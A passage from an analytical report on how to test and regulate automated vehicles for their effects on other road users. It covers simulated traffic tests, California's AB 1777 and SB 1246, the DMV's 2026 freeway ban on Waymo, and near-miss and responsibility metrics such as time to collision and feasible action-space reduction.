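Four years earlier, some of the same researchers (Feng and colleagues) had simulated about 20,000 kilometres of motorway traffic with each of several standard models of this kind. They called the resulting speeds and gaps "significantly abnormal and unnatural", and concluded that such models should not be used directly to build a natural driving environment. Their own method sampled each driver's next action from what real drivers had done in the same situation, and it matched the recorded speeds and gaps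 closely.

The comparison has limits. Feng and colleagues studied motorways and lacked the Virginia and Shanghai data that other researchers had used to calibrate the standard models, so they could not measure those models' errors. The 2025 test also adds human mistakes to the formula. The 2026 version cites the group's sampling methods and does not say that the formula controls its simulated traffic, yet it reports exactly the same crash rates, so it is unclear which simulated drivers produced them.

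The choice matters a great deal for crashes behind the vehicle. The standard formula has no reaction time, so the simulated driver starts braking the moment the gap begins to close. In the section 3 example, a car was one second behind an automated vehicle braking at 8 m/s², and its driver had 25 metres in which to stop. He crashed because, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, he needed 35 metres. With no reaction time, he would have needed only 15.

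In this kind of simulation, attentive drivers would hardly ever hit a vehicle that braked for no reason, so almost all the crashes would come from drivers who were ignoring it at that moment. Tuning the simulation to match the overall number of crashes in real records may make up for this on average. But those records come from people driving behind other people, so they can't be used to work out how often a driver would hit a vehicle that brakes when no human would.

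None of the published examples of crashes in the Driving Intelligence Test includes a pedestrian or cyclist, although the simulator can represent both. When the vehicle ahead stops, a cyclist has different options from a driver and can suffer more serious harm from a bad choice.

### From the simulator to the road

Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for their method, especially for the Driving Intelligence Test. They attribute the gap to the sensor data that the simulator gives the vehicle and to how the simulated people behave.

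The test avoided the sensor problem by bypassing Autoware's perception software and supplying the exact position of everything around the vehicle. Even with this information, Autoware crashed 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Because Autoware did not have to recognise anything, the test as run could not detect the fault described at the start of section 1, mistaking a plastic bag for something solid.

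They answer that testers can add realistic sensor data later, using commercial software that generates camera images and other sensor signals. This seems right in principle, and it will become necessary as more developers use a single neural network to go from camera images to driving decisions, which leaves no separate perception stage to bypass. Generating this data would also make each simulated mile slower to compute, and the images would have to be realistic enough to cause the same errors that the vehicle makes on real streets.

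Liu and colleagues say that reproducing human driving over long periods remains difficult. They see world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how a scene will develop, as a promising direction. Sun and colleagues warn that world models that generate realistic driving video often get people's behaviour wrong, and that the errors grow as the simulation runs.

The team also ran both tests with real vehicles at Mcity, to show that this was possible and not to judge either vehicle. One was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which still needs a supervising driver. It faced a car turning left across its path and a child-sized dummy stepping into the road. Both obstacles rode on low motorised platforms that a car can drive over without damaging them. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind.

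Ten passes are encouraging but prove little. Even if the cases had been a random sample, a vehicle that failed a quarter of them would still have had about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. These trials did test perception, since the Tesla had to find the dummies with its own cameras. No car followed the Tesla, so the trials could not show whether its stops would have caused trouble for traffic behind it.

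For the Driving Intelligence Test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove around the real track in simulated traffic. The Lincoln and the simulated drivers could respond to each other without putting any real car at risk. The Lincoln crashed in several ways, as in the full simulation. In one crash, a simulated driver ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed but still hit the virtual car. The team again bypassed perception, although the same equipment can draw virtual cars into the camera images so that the vehicle has to recognise them.

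Testing a real vehicle in simulated traffic could suit a test of effects on other road users, because the braking is real but the driver behind is simulated and cannot be hurt. The tester would know exactly how hard a heavy vehicle brakes on real tarmac, which simulators often get slightly wrong, and could repeat the same stop with a hundred different simulated drivers behind it.

Commercial developers have used parts of the programme. The University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) reports that researchers had begun several months of testing on a May Mobility vehicle, identical to those due to operate in Detroit, and planned to put it through both halves of the programme. An opinion piece from Mcity in The Hill reports that a range of commercial systems have taken the licence-style test, which exposed several faults that developers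 then had to correct. Published results from a commercial system in the simulated traffic would be more useful, because they would show whether the method can detect small differences between good vehicles.

Researchers also need to check the simulated following drivers against real ones, and the university may already have the equipment to do so. In a response to the US Department of Transportation, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) describes sensors at about 75 Ann Arbor intersections, linked to a system that can detect near misses. If automated vehicles drove there regularly, researchers could record how the drivers behind them respond to a sudden stop, and adjust the simulated drivers until they responded the same way.

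## The case for supervising vehicles once they are on the road

A simulator can produce only the kinds of problems its builders made possible. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles. They disrupted traffic and public transport, and emergency responders who tried to contact robotaxi companies waited up to 53 minutes, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, a press release from Dave Cortese, the state senator who introduced a bill on robotaxis. To find these problems in advance, a tester would have had to simulate a city without power, a whole fleet and the staff answering its phones.

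Supporters of supervision expect automated vehicles to keep causing problems that tests miss, however good the tests become. A vehicle's effect on other people depends on its software, the streets, the crowds and local police habits, all of which can change after the state grants a permit. Supporters therefore want the regulator to monitor each fleet, learn of problems quickly, and be able to fine the company or take its vehicles off particular roads. This doesn't require anyone to predict the harm, and the regulator can respond directly to incidents such as a blocked fire engine.

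### Notices of noncompliance

California police used to be unable to ticket a driverless vehicle that broke a traffic law, because there was no driver to cite. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that the San Bruno police posted photographs in September 2025 after officers found they could not issue a ticket. The California Legislature had passed Assembly Bill (AB) 1777 in 2024 to fill this gap, but the relevant part did not take effect until 1 July 2026.

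Since then, an officer who sees an apparent violation has been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The motoring site Wheelfront reports that the company must send details of the incident to the DMV, within 24 hours if the violation is serious. The California DMV's press release said police could now "cite" companies, which suggests a ticket, but Wheelfront reports that the notice carries no fine.

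The notice is mainly useful as information. It comes from a police officer with no stake in the fleet, whereas the company itself supplies the braking and immobilization reports described in section 2. If the DMV receives ten notices about vehicles rolling through the same kind of junction, it has a reason to ask questions.

But an officer can issue a notice only if they are there and the vehicle appears to have broken a law. If a robotaxi hesitates in front of a cyclist, who then swerves into the kerb, the officer may have no violation to record. And if two fleets broke the law equally often, the one in the more heavily patrolled city would receive more notices, so the DMV would need to allow for differences in policing before using the counts to compare companies.

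### Emergency geofencing

AB 1777 also lets emergency officials, such as dispatchers, police officers and firefighters, order driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The official sends the company an emergency geofencing message specifying the area and how long vehicles should stay out of it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. Agencies have to arrange this beforehand, because a company has 30 business days to supply the information officials need to start sending messages.

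The two-minute limit covers sending the instruction but not getting the vehicles out, and a robotaxi doing 30 miles an hour travels a mile in that time. According to the California DMV's press release, vehicles inside the zone must exit and no more may enter, but the adopted rule requires only an instruction to the fleet. That wording came after commenters objected that the draft went further than AB 1777, and the department brought its definition of an avoidance area into line with the law.

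Geofencing should work well for a large fire that lasts for hours. It is much less suited to a short incident, because the crew may finish before anyone thinks to send a message. It also applies only to emergencies, which the law defines as sudden, unexpected occurrences demanding immediate action. A road closure that a contractor planned weeks earlier does not seem to fit that definition.

Officials can also telephone the company or speak through the vehicle's voice device, and the company must connect them to a person within 30 seconds (section 2). A wait like the 53 minutes in December 2025 would now be more than a hundred times the limit. Companies have a reason to meet the limit, because AB 1777 forbids the DMV to renew a permit, or add to the roads and conditions it covers, unless the company certifies that it complies. Heavy trucks are exempt from the certification and the voice device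 requirement, but not from the telephone line requirement.

### Restricting a permit

The DMV controls a fleet mainly through its permit. Under section 228.22 of California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can reduce the number of vehicles in an area, cut operating hours, or require a test driver or support worker on board. It can also remove places, types of road or kinds of weather from the operational design domain. The department's press release also mentions speed limits.

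A regulator that could only suspend a whole fleet might wait to act until someone had died. A narrower restriction does less damage to the company and its passengers, so the regulator can use it earlier and on weaker evidence.

The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can act at once, and a request for a hearing does not stop the order. Section 228.22 sets no minimum number of incidents or injuries for an imminent hazard. The section covers deployment permits but refers to hazards from "testing", which looks like a drafting error. A company would probably gain little by arguing about the error, because Section 228.24 gives the department the same immediate power over hazards from deployment.

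To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The department lifts the restriction once it is satisfied.

### The freeway restriction of November 2026

Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its vehicles drove into active construction zones. The company stopped its freeway service that month, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrective actions followed. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says the company's federal recall report described vehicles entering closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Freeway trips were starting again by 29 July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*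 (2026).

On 5 November three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers drive in front of traffic to slow it. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo vehicle to make it slow, which is the forced swerving described in section 1.

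California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state starting 11 November. The order covers the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A department spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the vehicles posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The order became public on 17 November, as the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026) and other outlets reported.

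Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions in the US 101 work zone, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other places it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November the department had given no date for a decision.

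Anyone judging vehicles by crashes and injuries would have found no reason to act here. Waymo has often cited its crash record, but the comparison with human drivers in section 4 does not cover freeways.

Waymo could make the better argument that the freeway ban may move risk instead of removing it, because people who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway will drive themselves or take one along city streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake. The department's public statement gave no rate of incursions per mile for human drivers or Waymo's vehicles, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's vehicles are worse.

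The department's better argument is that the incursions happened again. Waymo knew about the problem in May, recalled its vehicles in June and presumably checked its remedy before going back to the freeways, yet three vehicles entered the same closure in November. Any checks it made were evidently not enough. A vehicle at freeway speed could also kill several workers at once, and they can do little to protect themselves. A temporary restriction on one type of road therefore seems proportionate, even though nobody had been hurt.

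The case is weaker evidence that such harms are impossible to foresee. Closed lanes are an ordinary part of driving, and a tester could set out cones on a track on the first day of testing. But it seems hard to foresee which arrangement of cones, signs and parked trucks will confuse a particular version of the software.

### SB 1246 and blocked emergency crews

Cortese adds a case to the San Francisco fire department's incidents in section 3. In August 2025, an automated vehicle became stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. A Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it. Cortese was promoting his bill and had reason to choose striking examples, but the case does show that a telephone line is not enough when a vehicle will not respond to remote staff, because someone then has to go to it.

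In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) says that robotaxi companies had no duty to send anybody. The governor signed Cortese's bill, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it will create that duty when it takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

The law requires companies to employ or hire "local incident technicians" with the authority and ability to move or tow a vehicle. A company must dispatch one immediately when it learns that a vehicle is stuck and needs help on the spot, is obstructing traffic or has created a hazard, or when an emergency official or a 911 centre asks for one. The law counts a city's traffic and parking officers as emergency officials for this purpose.

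A city attorney or county counsel can sue a company that breaks these rules, and the city or county keeps the money. A court may impose up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the dispatch duties and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes.

Those 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, which may be well after the obstruction starts. Suppose a robotaxi stops across the exit of a fire station at 2:00. The crew spends ten minutes with remote staff who cannot move it, then requests a technician at 2:10, who tows it away at 2:39. The fire engine has been stuck for 39 minutes, but the $10,000 penalty does not apply because only 29 of them count. The penalty probably would not have applied to the Redwood City vehicle either.

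| Rule | When the time starts | Limit | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | An official calls | 30 seconds | A person answers |
| Geofencing message | The company receives it | 2 minutes | The company directs its fleet |
| Notice of noncompliance | The company receives it | 72 hours | The company responds |
| Obstruction penalty (from July 2028) | An official requests a technician | 30 minutes | The vehicle stops interfering |

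Only the last of these limits depends on whether the vehicle has got out of the way.

An earlier draft was stricter. As the California Assembly Transportation Committee described it in June 2026, the draft covered any commercial automated vehicle that blocked a travel lane, crosswalk, bicycle lane or fire hydrant. With some exceptions, the company would have had to move the vehicle within five minutes of detecting the obstruction if it could still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed staff or a tow truck. These limits would have applied when a vehicle blocked ordinary traffic, such as a commuter bus, as well as when it blocked an ambulance. Under the enacted law, the company must still send a technician when its vehicle blocks ordinary traffic, but there is no deadline for clearing the road. The DMV must publish guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive, but the law's penalties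 do not apply to companies that miss them.

The penalties are also small compared with the cost of staff. If a technician costs $40 an hour, keeping one on duty around the clock costs about $350,000 a year, as much as 35 of the largest penalties. A company that considered only the penalties might decide to pay them instead. Losing access to California's freeways probably costs Waymo far more, so the DMV's power over permits should remain the stronger deterrent.

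SB 1246 deals more directly with failures like the one in December 2025. If a shared fault disables a substantial number of vehicles in one area and may create a hazard, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected vehicles are and send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely. It must also secure enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions it expects to need at once. The law excuses slow remote help if the phone network fails for reasons outside the company's control. This exception could cover a repeat of the North Beach stoppage in section 3, but the company would still have to send technicians.

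The law's reporting rule may be its most useful part for measuring effects on other people. Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of obstructions, requests from emergency officials and technicians' response times, and the department must publish summaries for each company. A city could then see which fleet takes longest to clear a street.

### Who should supervise

Cities want more than a right to sue. After the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, San Diego transport officials said that local governments needed more control over how automated vehicles operate (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). City staff know which lane a fire engine uses to leave its station and when a school lets out, and residents complain to them first. SB 1246 includes a finding that neither the DMV nor the Public Utilities Commission is responsible for balancing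 all the public interests involved.

A robotaxi travelling from San Francisco to San Jose passes through more than a dozen cities. If each city set its own rules on hours, fleet size and permitted streets, the trip could become impossible without anyone being safer. The state might sensibly keep control of permits but let cities designate particular places where robotaxis may not wait or stop, such as the road outside a fire station. SB 1246 instead lets cities enforce duties that the state has set, and preserves any other enforcement powers they already have.

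Critics of the bill objected that California was changing its rules too often. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argued that a spring 2026 draft would restart a two-year process. The DMV had taken comments on three versions of its rules between April 2025 and February 2026. The foundation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, also called the bill's mandates rigid.

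Those objections were stronger against the draft than they are against the enacted law. The Legislature dropped a requirement for at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, which could have made companies maintain a staffing level that better software would make unnecessary. The final text also repeats AB 1777's emergency duties almost word for word and adds to them, and companies have until July 2028 to prepare. Because of that delay, for 21 months after the governor signed the law, a fire crew blocked by a stuck robotaxi cannot rely on the law to bring a technician.

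### What supervision depends on

Supervision can detect effects that no permit test in California measures, including delays to fire crews and danger to road workers, but only after those people have been exposed to them. Waymo's vehicles had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times by the time the company filed its recall report, and each time the safety of anyone working there depended partly on luck. The three vehicles in November added to the risk. If a fault kills someone the first time it appears, the regulator cannot act in time to save that person.

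Regulators also depend on someone noticing an incident. The traffic break on Interstate 280 became widely known because a driver filmed it, and work crews or patrol officers are likely to report a car among the cones. But regulators may never hear that a robotaxi illegally passed a school bus, as in the cases in section 1, unless the bus driver reports it or a camera records it.

 

Effects that leave the least evidence, such as forced braking and fright, therefore get the least supervision. Regulators could narrow this gap by looking for problems themselves, such as by asking bus operators and road crews for their records, instead of waiting for a video to spread.

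Regulators that supervise fleets still need tests, because after restricting a fleet they eventually have to decide whether to let it back. Suppose the DMV wanted evidence that Waymo's vehicles wrongly enter fewer than one in 100 closed work zones. Waymo would need about 300 encounters without an error, by the 3/*n* rule from section 4. One in 100 would still be far too many for a large fleet, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free encounters. Waymo can gather some of these on real freeways with its specialists at the wheel, but would probably have to stage or simulate most of them.

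## How to measure what a vehicle does to others

Regulators can supervise effects such as forced braking only if someone can count them. Whether anyone can is the first disagreement among the four views of how to judge automated vehicles. People who prefer crash counts have reason to doubt that anyone can measure an effect that doesn't lead to a crash, or fairly determine who caused it. Supporters of simulated traffic think a tester can do both.

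A faster version of the braking example in section 3 helps with both problems. A car follows 20 metres behind an automated vehicle, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 20 × 1.5 = 30 metres before braking and 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres while braking, so it needs 58.6 metres to stop.

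To stop in time, he has the 20-metre gap plus the distance the vehicle ahead takes to stop. If that vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 28.6 metres, which leaves him 48.6 metres, and he hits it. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops in 66.7 metres, which leaves him 86.7 metres, and he stops with 28 metres to spare. He crashes whenever the vehicle ahead brakes harder than about 5.2 m/s².

### Measures of a near miss

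Time to collision is how long two road users have before they collide if neither changes speed or direction, calculated as the gap divided by the closing speed. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions, traces the measure to work by Hayward in 1972. In the example, the time to collision is infinite when the vehicle ahead starts to brake, because the two speeds are equal. By the time the driver behind reacts, it has fallen to 1.2 seconds if the vehicle ahead is braking at 7 m/s², and to 3.7 seconds if it is braking at 3 m/s². The measure distinguishes the two stops well, but it does not show the danger beforehand, because two cars one second apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision even though the short gap makes a sudden stop dangerous.

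Post-encroachment time suits paths that cross:

post-encroachment time = when the second road user arrives − when the first one leaves

If a cyclist clears the crossing point at 4.0 seconds and a robotaxi reaches it at 5.2, the gap is 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues add a minus sign when the automated vehicle goes first, which records who gave way. But neither version measures how much giving way disrupted the road user who did it. A cyclist who had to brake to a standstill may still have a gap of five seconds, which looks comfortable.

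The third measure is the least braking that would prevent a collision. For the driver behind a vehicle that is stopping, it is

braking needed = speed² ÷ [2 × (road available − road covered while reacting)]

In the example, the driver must brake at 400 ÷ [2 × (86.7 − 30)] = 3.5 m/s² when the vehicle ahead stops gently. When it stops hard, he must brake at 10.8 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The difference of 7.3 m/s² is the extra braking that the harder stop forces on him. This seems the most useful of the three measures for a permit test, because it shows how much braking one vehicle forces on another driver. To calculate it, the tester must know the speed and distance of the car behind, which California's braking reports leave out.

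A tester also needs to know whether the braking was necessary. *HABIT* (2025), a simulated test of how vehicles deal with pedestrians, uses a false positive braking rate, the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crossed. If a vehicle brakes 50 times and nobody crosses in ten of those cases, the rate is 20%. But the rate would fall if the vehicle met more pedestrians who crossed, so needless stops per mile would be a better figure for a regulator.

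### Whether near misses predict crashes

The usual argument for counting near misses is that traffic events form a pyramid, with a few fatal crashes at the top, more injury crashes below them and many near misses further down. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) gives this rationale. If the layers keep roughly the same proportions, a tester can estimate crashes from near misses without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

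The largest recent check, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. It compared hard braking detected through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did. In both states, roads with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes.

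The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. Assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, a Virginia road with twice the rate of hard braking had about 17% more crashes per mile driven, compared with about 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues call the relationship strong, which is hard to accept for California. The braking data came from a single month, September 2025, and the crash data from earlier years, so the comparison can reflect only things that change slowly, such as the layout of a junction.

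*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) reports a closer link from a smaller study. Hard braking correlated strongly with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights, though eight is a small sample. The link was clearest for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line, where drivers presumably expect it least.

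Both studies compare places, and they show that people crash more on roads where they often brake hard. Because neither study compares vehicles, they don't show that a vehicle which makes others brake hard will cause more crashes than one which doesn't, and a permit test would depend on that being true.

*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that near-miss measures can rank situations by severity but cannot give the absolute risk of a crash. It says there is no agreement about how dangerous a time to collision between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds is, and that countless encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Statisticians sometimes try to estimate crash risk from near misses using extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the closest calls and extends it to the point of contact, but this requires assumptions about the curve's shape that are hard to check. Li, Cao and colleagues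 still want safety models to learn from near misses, because crashes alone are too rare.

A regulator may only need to rank an automated vehicle against a reference driver. A tester could put both on the same simulated road and compare how often each forces a follower to brake harder than, say, 5 m/s². This would show which of the two demands more of other road users, but not how many people the vehicle will injure. The link between near misses and crashes should also be more reliable for the driver behind, who is human, than for the automated vehicle. A computer that reacts in a fifth of a second can avoid a crash at a gap too short for a person, so its near misses may not indicate the same risk as a human's.

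### Dividing the crash between two drivers

The driver in the example was following too closely. With a gap of more than 30 metres, he would have stopped in time even behind the hard-braking vehicle. The crash therefore happened only because of both the hard braking and the short gap, and the share attributed to the automated vehicle depends on what the regulator compares it with. In the table, the driver behind stays the same and only the baseline for the vehicle ahead changes.

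| Baseline for the automated vehicle | What happens in the baseline | Share due to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| It is not on the road | No crash | All |
| It brakes at 3 m/s², which was enough for the hazard | No crash | All |
| A child steps out 29 metres ahead, so it has to brake at 6.9 m/s² | The same crash | None |
| A human driver, who brakes this hard without cause one-fifth as often | One-fifth as many crashes | Four-fifths, over many such crashes |

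The first baseline doesn't distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag, so it is a poor guide to how a vehicle should drive. It is still the right baseline for a city that wants to know whether a fleet adds crashes to its streets.

The regulator could also hold the driver behind to a standard, such as a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed. If either party had kept to its standard, there would have been no crash, so each could attribute the whole crash to the other's lapse. A common way to divide such a result is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could depart from their standards. In both possible orders, the crash happens only when the second lapse is added. Each party comes second in one of the two orders, so each is assigned half of the crash.

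The automated vehicle's share of a half depends on how many lapses the standard counts. Suppose the standard also requires drivers to react in less than a second, and that reacting this fast would also have prevented the crash. There are then three lapses, two of them by the driver behind, and each gets a third. The automated vehicle's share falls from a half to a third, although the events on the road are the same.

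An insurer has to decide each party's share of the blame for a crash, but a regulator deciding on a permit may not need to. The vehicle will meet drivers who follow too closely, and the regulator can't remove them from traffic. It needs to know how many more or fewer crashes happen when these drivers follow the automated vehicle than when they follow a careful human driver. This comparison is also reasonably fair to the company, since its vehicle and the human face the same tailgaters.

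### Extra cost to another driver

Research on courteous driving offers a way to extend the comparison beyond crashes. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, gave a simulated car a penalty for the inconvenience it caused a human driver:

penalty = max(0, the other driver's cost now − the other driver's cost in the baseline)

The driver's cost combines safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a goal. The simulated car minimises its own cost plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's weight. When λ is zero, the car changes lanes into a small gap and forces the human to brake. As λ rises, the car leaves more room, and if the human is going fast enough, it waits and merges behind. The car gets no credit for making the human better off than in the baseline, because people tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size.

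Sun and colleagues measured inconvenience to a human driver against three baselines: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help the human, or the car carries on as it was. These often lead to the same behaviour, but not when the human wants to turn right into the path of the courteous car as it comes from the left. The courteous car slows down and lets the human go first under the first two baselines, but goes first under the third, because the human would have had to wait anyway. A company that chose the third baseline could therefore truthfully report that its car caused no inconvenience, even though the driver had to wait.

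People seem to drive with some courtesy of this kind. The researchers fitted cost functions to 100 lane changes filmed on Interstate 80 in California and tested them on another 53. The version with the courtesy term predicted the drivers' behavior more accurately. So a human baseline includes some consideration for others, and a vehicle that ignores the people behind it may compare badly even if it never crashes.

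In one simulation of the method, the car had to be courteous to one human driver while a third vehicle waited behind. With a large enough λ, the car backed up to block the third vehicle until the favoured driver had passed. The researchers say that this may not be practical on real roads and that being courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem.

### Taking away other people's options

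George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, open with almost the same problem as the example above. An automated vehicle brakes abruptly for a child, another car hits it from behind, and somebody has to say who is responsible. Their answer is to count the safe moves that one road user takes away from another:

restriction = (safe moves under the default − safe moves actually left) ÷ safe moves under the default

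The default is what the first road user is expected to do under the rules or customs of the road. A score of 1 means the other person has no safe move left, and a negative score means they have more freedom than the default would have given them.

They tested the idea on a grid where each road user can stay put or move up to four squares in any of four directions. In one case, a road user moves one square towards somebody in the same lane. If the default is to stay still, this action cuts the other's safe moves from six to five and scores 1/6, or 0.17, which counts as pushy. If the default is to move two squares, the other would have had only four safe moves, so the same action scores −0.25 and counts as considerate.

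George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, replaced the squares with continuous acceleration in any direction. The table uses a simplified version for the two cars. The driver behind can only brake, at any rate up to 7 m/s².

| Braking of the vehicle ahead | Safe braking left to the driver behind | Score if the default is constant speed | Score if the default is 3 m/s² | Score if the default is 7 m/s² |
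|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 3.5 to 7 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 m/s² | 6.7 to 7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | −1 |
| 7 m/s² | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row shows that the measure can detect a risk even when nobody crashes. If the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the driver behind avoids a crash with almost no margin, and the first two defaults give a score of 0.9 or more. The last column shows why a tester can't use the score alone. If a child in the road makes 7 m/s² the proper response, a vehicle that brakes less gets a favorable score for its effect on the driver behind, even though it hits the child.

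The measure also works when a robotaxi passes a cyclist very closely on a parallel path. The older measures, time to collision and post-encroachment time, are undefined in this case because the paths never cross, even though the cyclist has lost room to steer around a pothole. The newer measure is therefore one of the few candidates for measuring close passes that frighten people without touching them.

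The main weakness of George and colleagues' 2023 measure for this purpose is that it considers only one moment, and they acknowledge that it leaves out past behaviour. Compared with a default of 3 m/s², the hard stop would score about 0.6 instead of 1 if the driver behind had kept a 40-metre gap. The automated vehicle gets a higher score because the other driver chose to follow closely. The measure also treats every possible move as equally likely.

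A single crash can also produce two sets of responsibility shares, one for what happened to each road user. In one of the 2025 cases, a road user speeds up and collides with another who is gently slowing ahead. The one in front gets 0.2 of the responsibility for what happened to the one behind, while the two get 0.5 each for what happened to the one in front. The researchers suggest that this could help to divide the cost of each party's damage separately.

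Comparing one vehicle at a time fails when two vehicles are each enough to cause the harm. If two robotaxis stop one behind the other in a single lane, removing either would leave the lane blocked, so each scores zero even though together they block it. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) score groups as well as individuals in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*. They then rank the members of each group. They could instead divide the group's score using Shapley values, but that requires a comparison for every possible group, or 1,024 comparisons for ten road users.

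Tests so far have used a grid with eight road users who don't react to one another. Group effects were strongest where the road users were close together and crossing aggressively, as one would expect at a busy junction. When the stalled vehicles all belong to one company, as in North Beach in 2023, the regulator can avoid the problem by treating the fleet as a single driver.

### Running the same traffic twice

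Rerunning simulated traffic, as in section 5, measures effects on others more directly. In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with nine general-purpose AI models that drove a simulated car through typed commands. For each of 112 tasks, they first let the traffic simulator's own driver control the car and recorded what happened to everyone else. Then they had one of the models drive the car and kept the rest of the set-up the same. They counted the other vehicles' extra collisions, failed trips and delays.

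In the 32 tasks with several AI-driven cars, each of the nine models reduced the share of surrounding vehicles that reached their destinations. GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions of its own in any task, so a test scored on collisions would have ranked it joint first. But it averaged 11.4 kilometres an hour and, of the seven models compared on this point, placed the largest overall burden on other vehicles. In the single-car tasks, that burden came mostly from delays and missed trips.

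These models are not commercial driving systems, and the baseline was a simulated driver instead of a person. The results provide little evidence about robotaxis, but they show that the comparison is practical and can reverse a ranking.

Yang and colleagues count each vehicle's delay in full, even when other vehicles save time. This protects the people who are delayed, but it can also make chance variation look like harm. In any rerun, some vehicles arrive later and others earlier by chance, and the rule counts only the late ones. Even a perfect copy of the reference driver could appear to cause delay if the runs differ at random. A tester using the rule should first compare repeated runs of the reference driver to see how much of the delay is noise.

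### From one follower to a whole street

A vehicle's braking can also affect people too far back to see it. Suppose a robotaxi slows by 2 metres per second, and each driver behind slows by 10% more than the one in front. The tenth driver behind would slow by 2 × 1.1¹⁰ = 5.2 metres per second, and the twentieth by 13.5 metres per second, enough to stop traffic moving at 30 miles an hour. If each driver instead slowed by 10% less than the one in front, the tenth would slow by only 0.7 metres per second and would hardly notice.

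Automated vehicles could improve or worsen traffic flow. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites road experiments in which one carefully controlled vehicle damped stop-and-go waves among human drivers, and others in which commercial adaptive cruise control amplified them. The paper's own test, from November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to score driving software by the traffic it produces.

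The test uses simulated copies of streets in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. It covers eight areas in each city, for a total of 48 scenarios. Half the scenarios have steady traffic, and a quarter have a bottleneck such as a closed lane. In the remaining quarter, a lead car slows sharply and the tester watches the cars behind it. Every scenario runs twice, once with the tested software driving all the vehicles and once with it driving about 30% of them.

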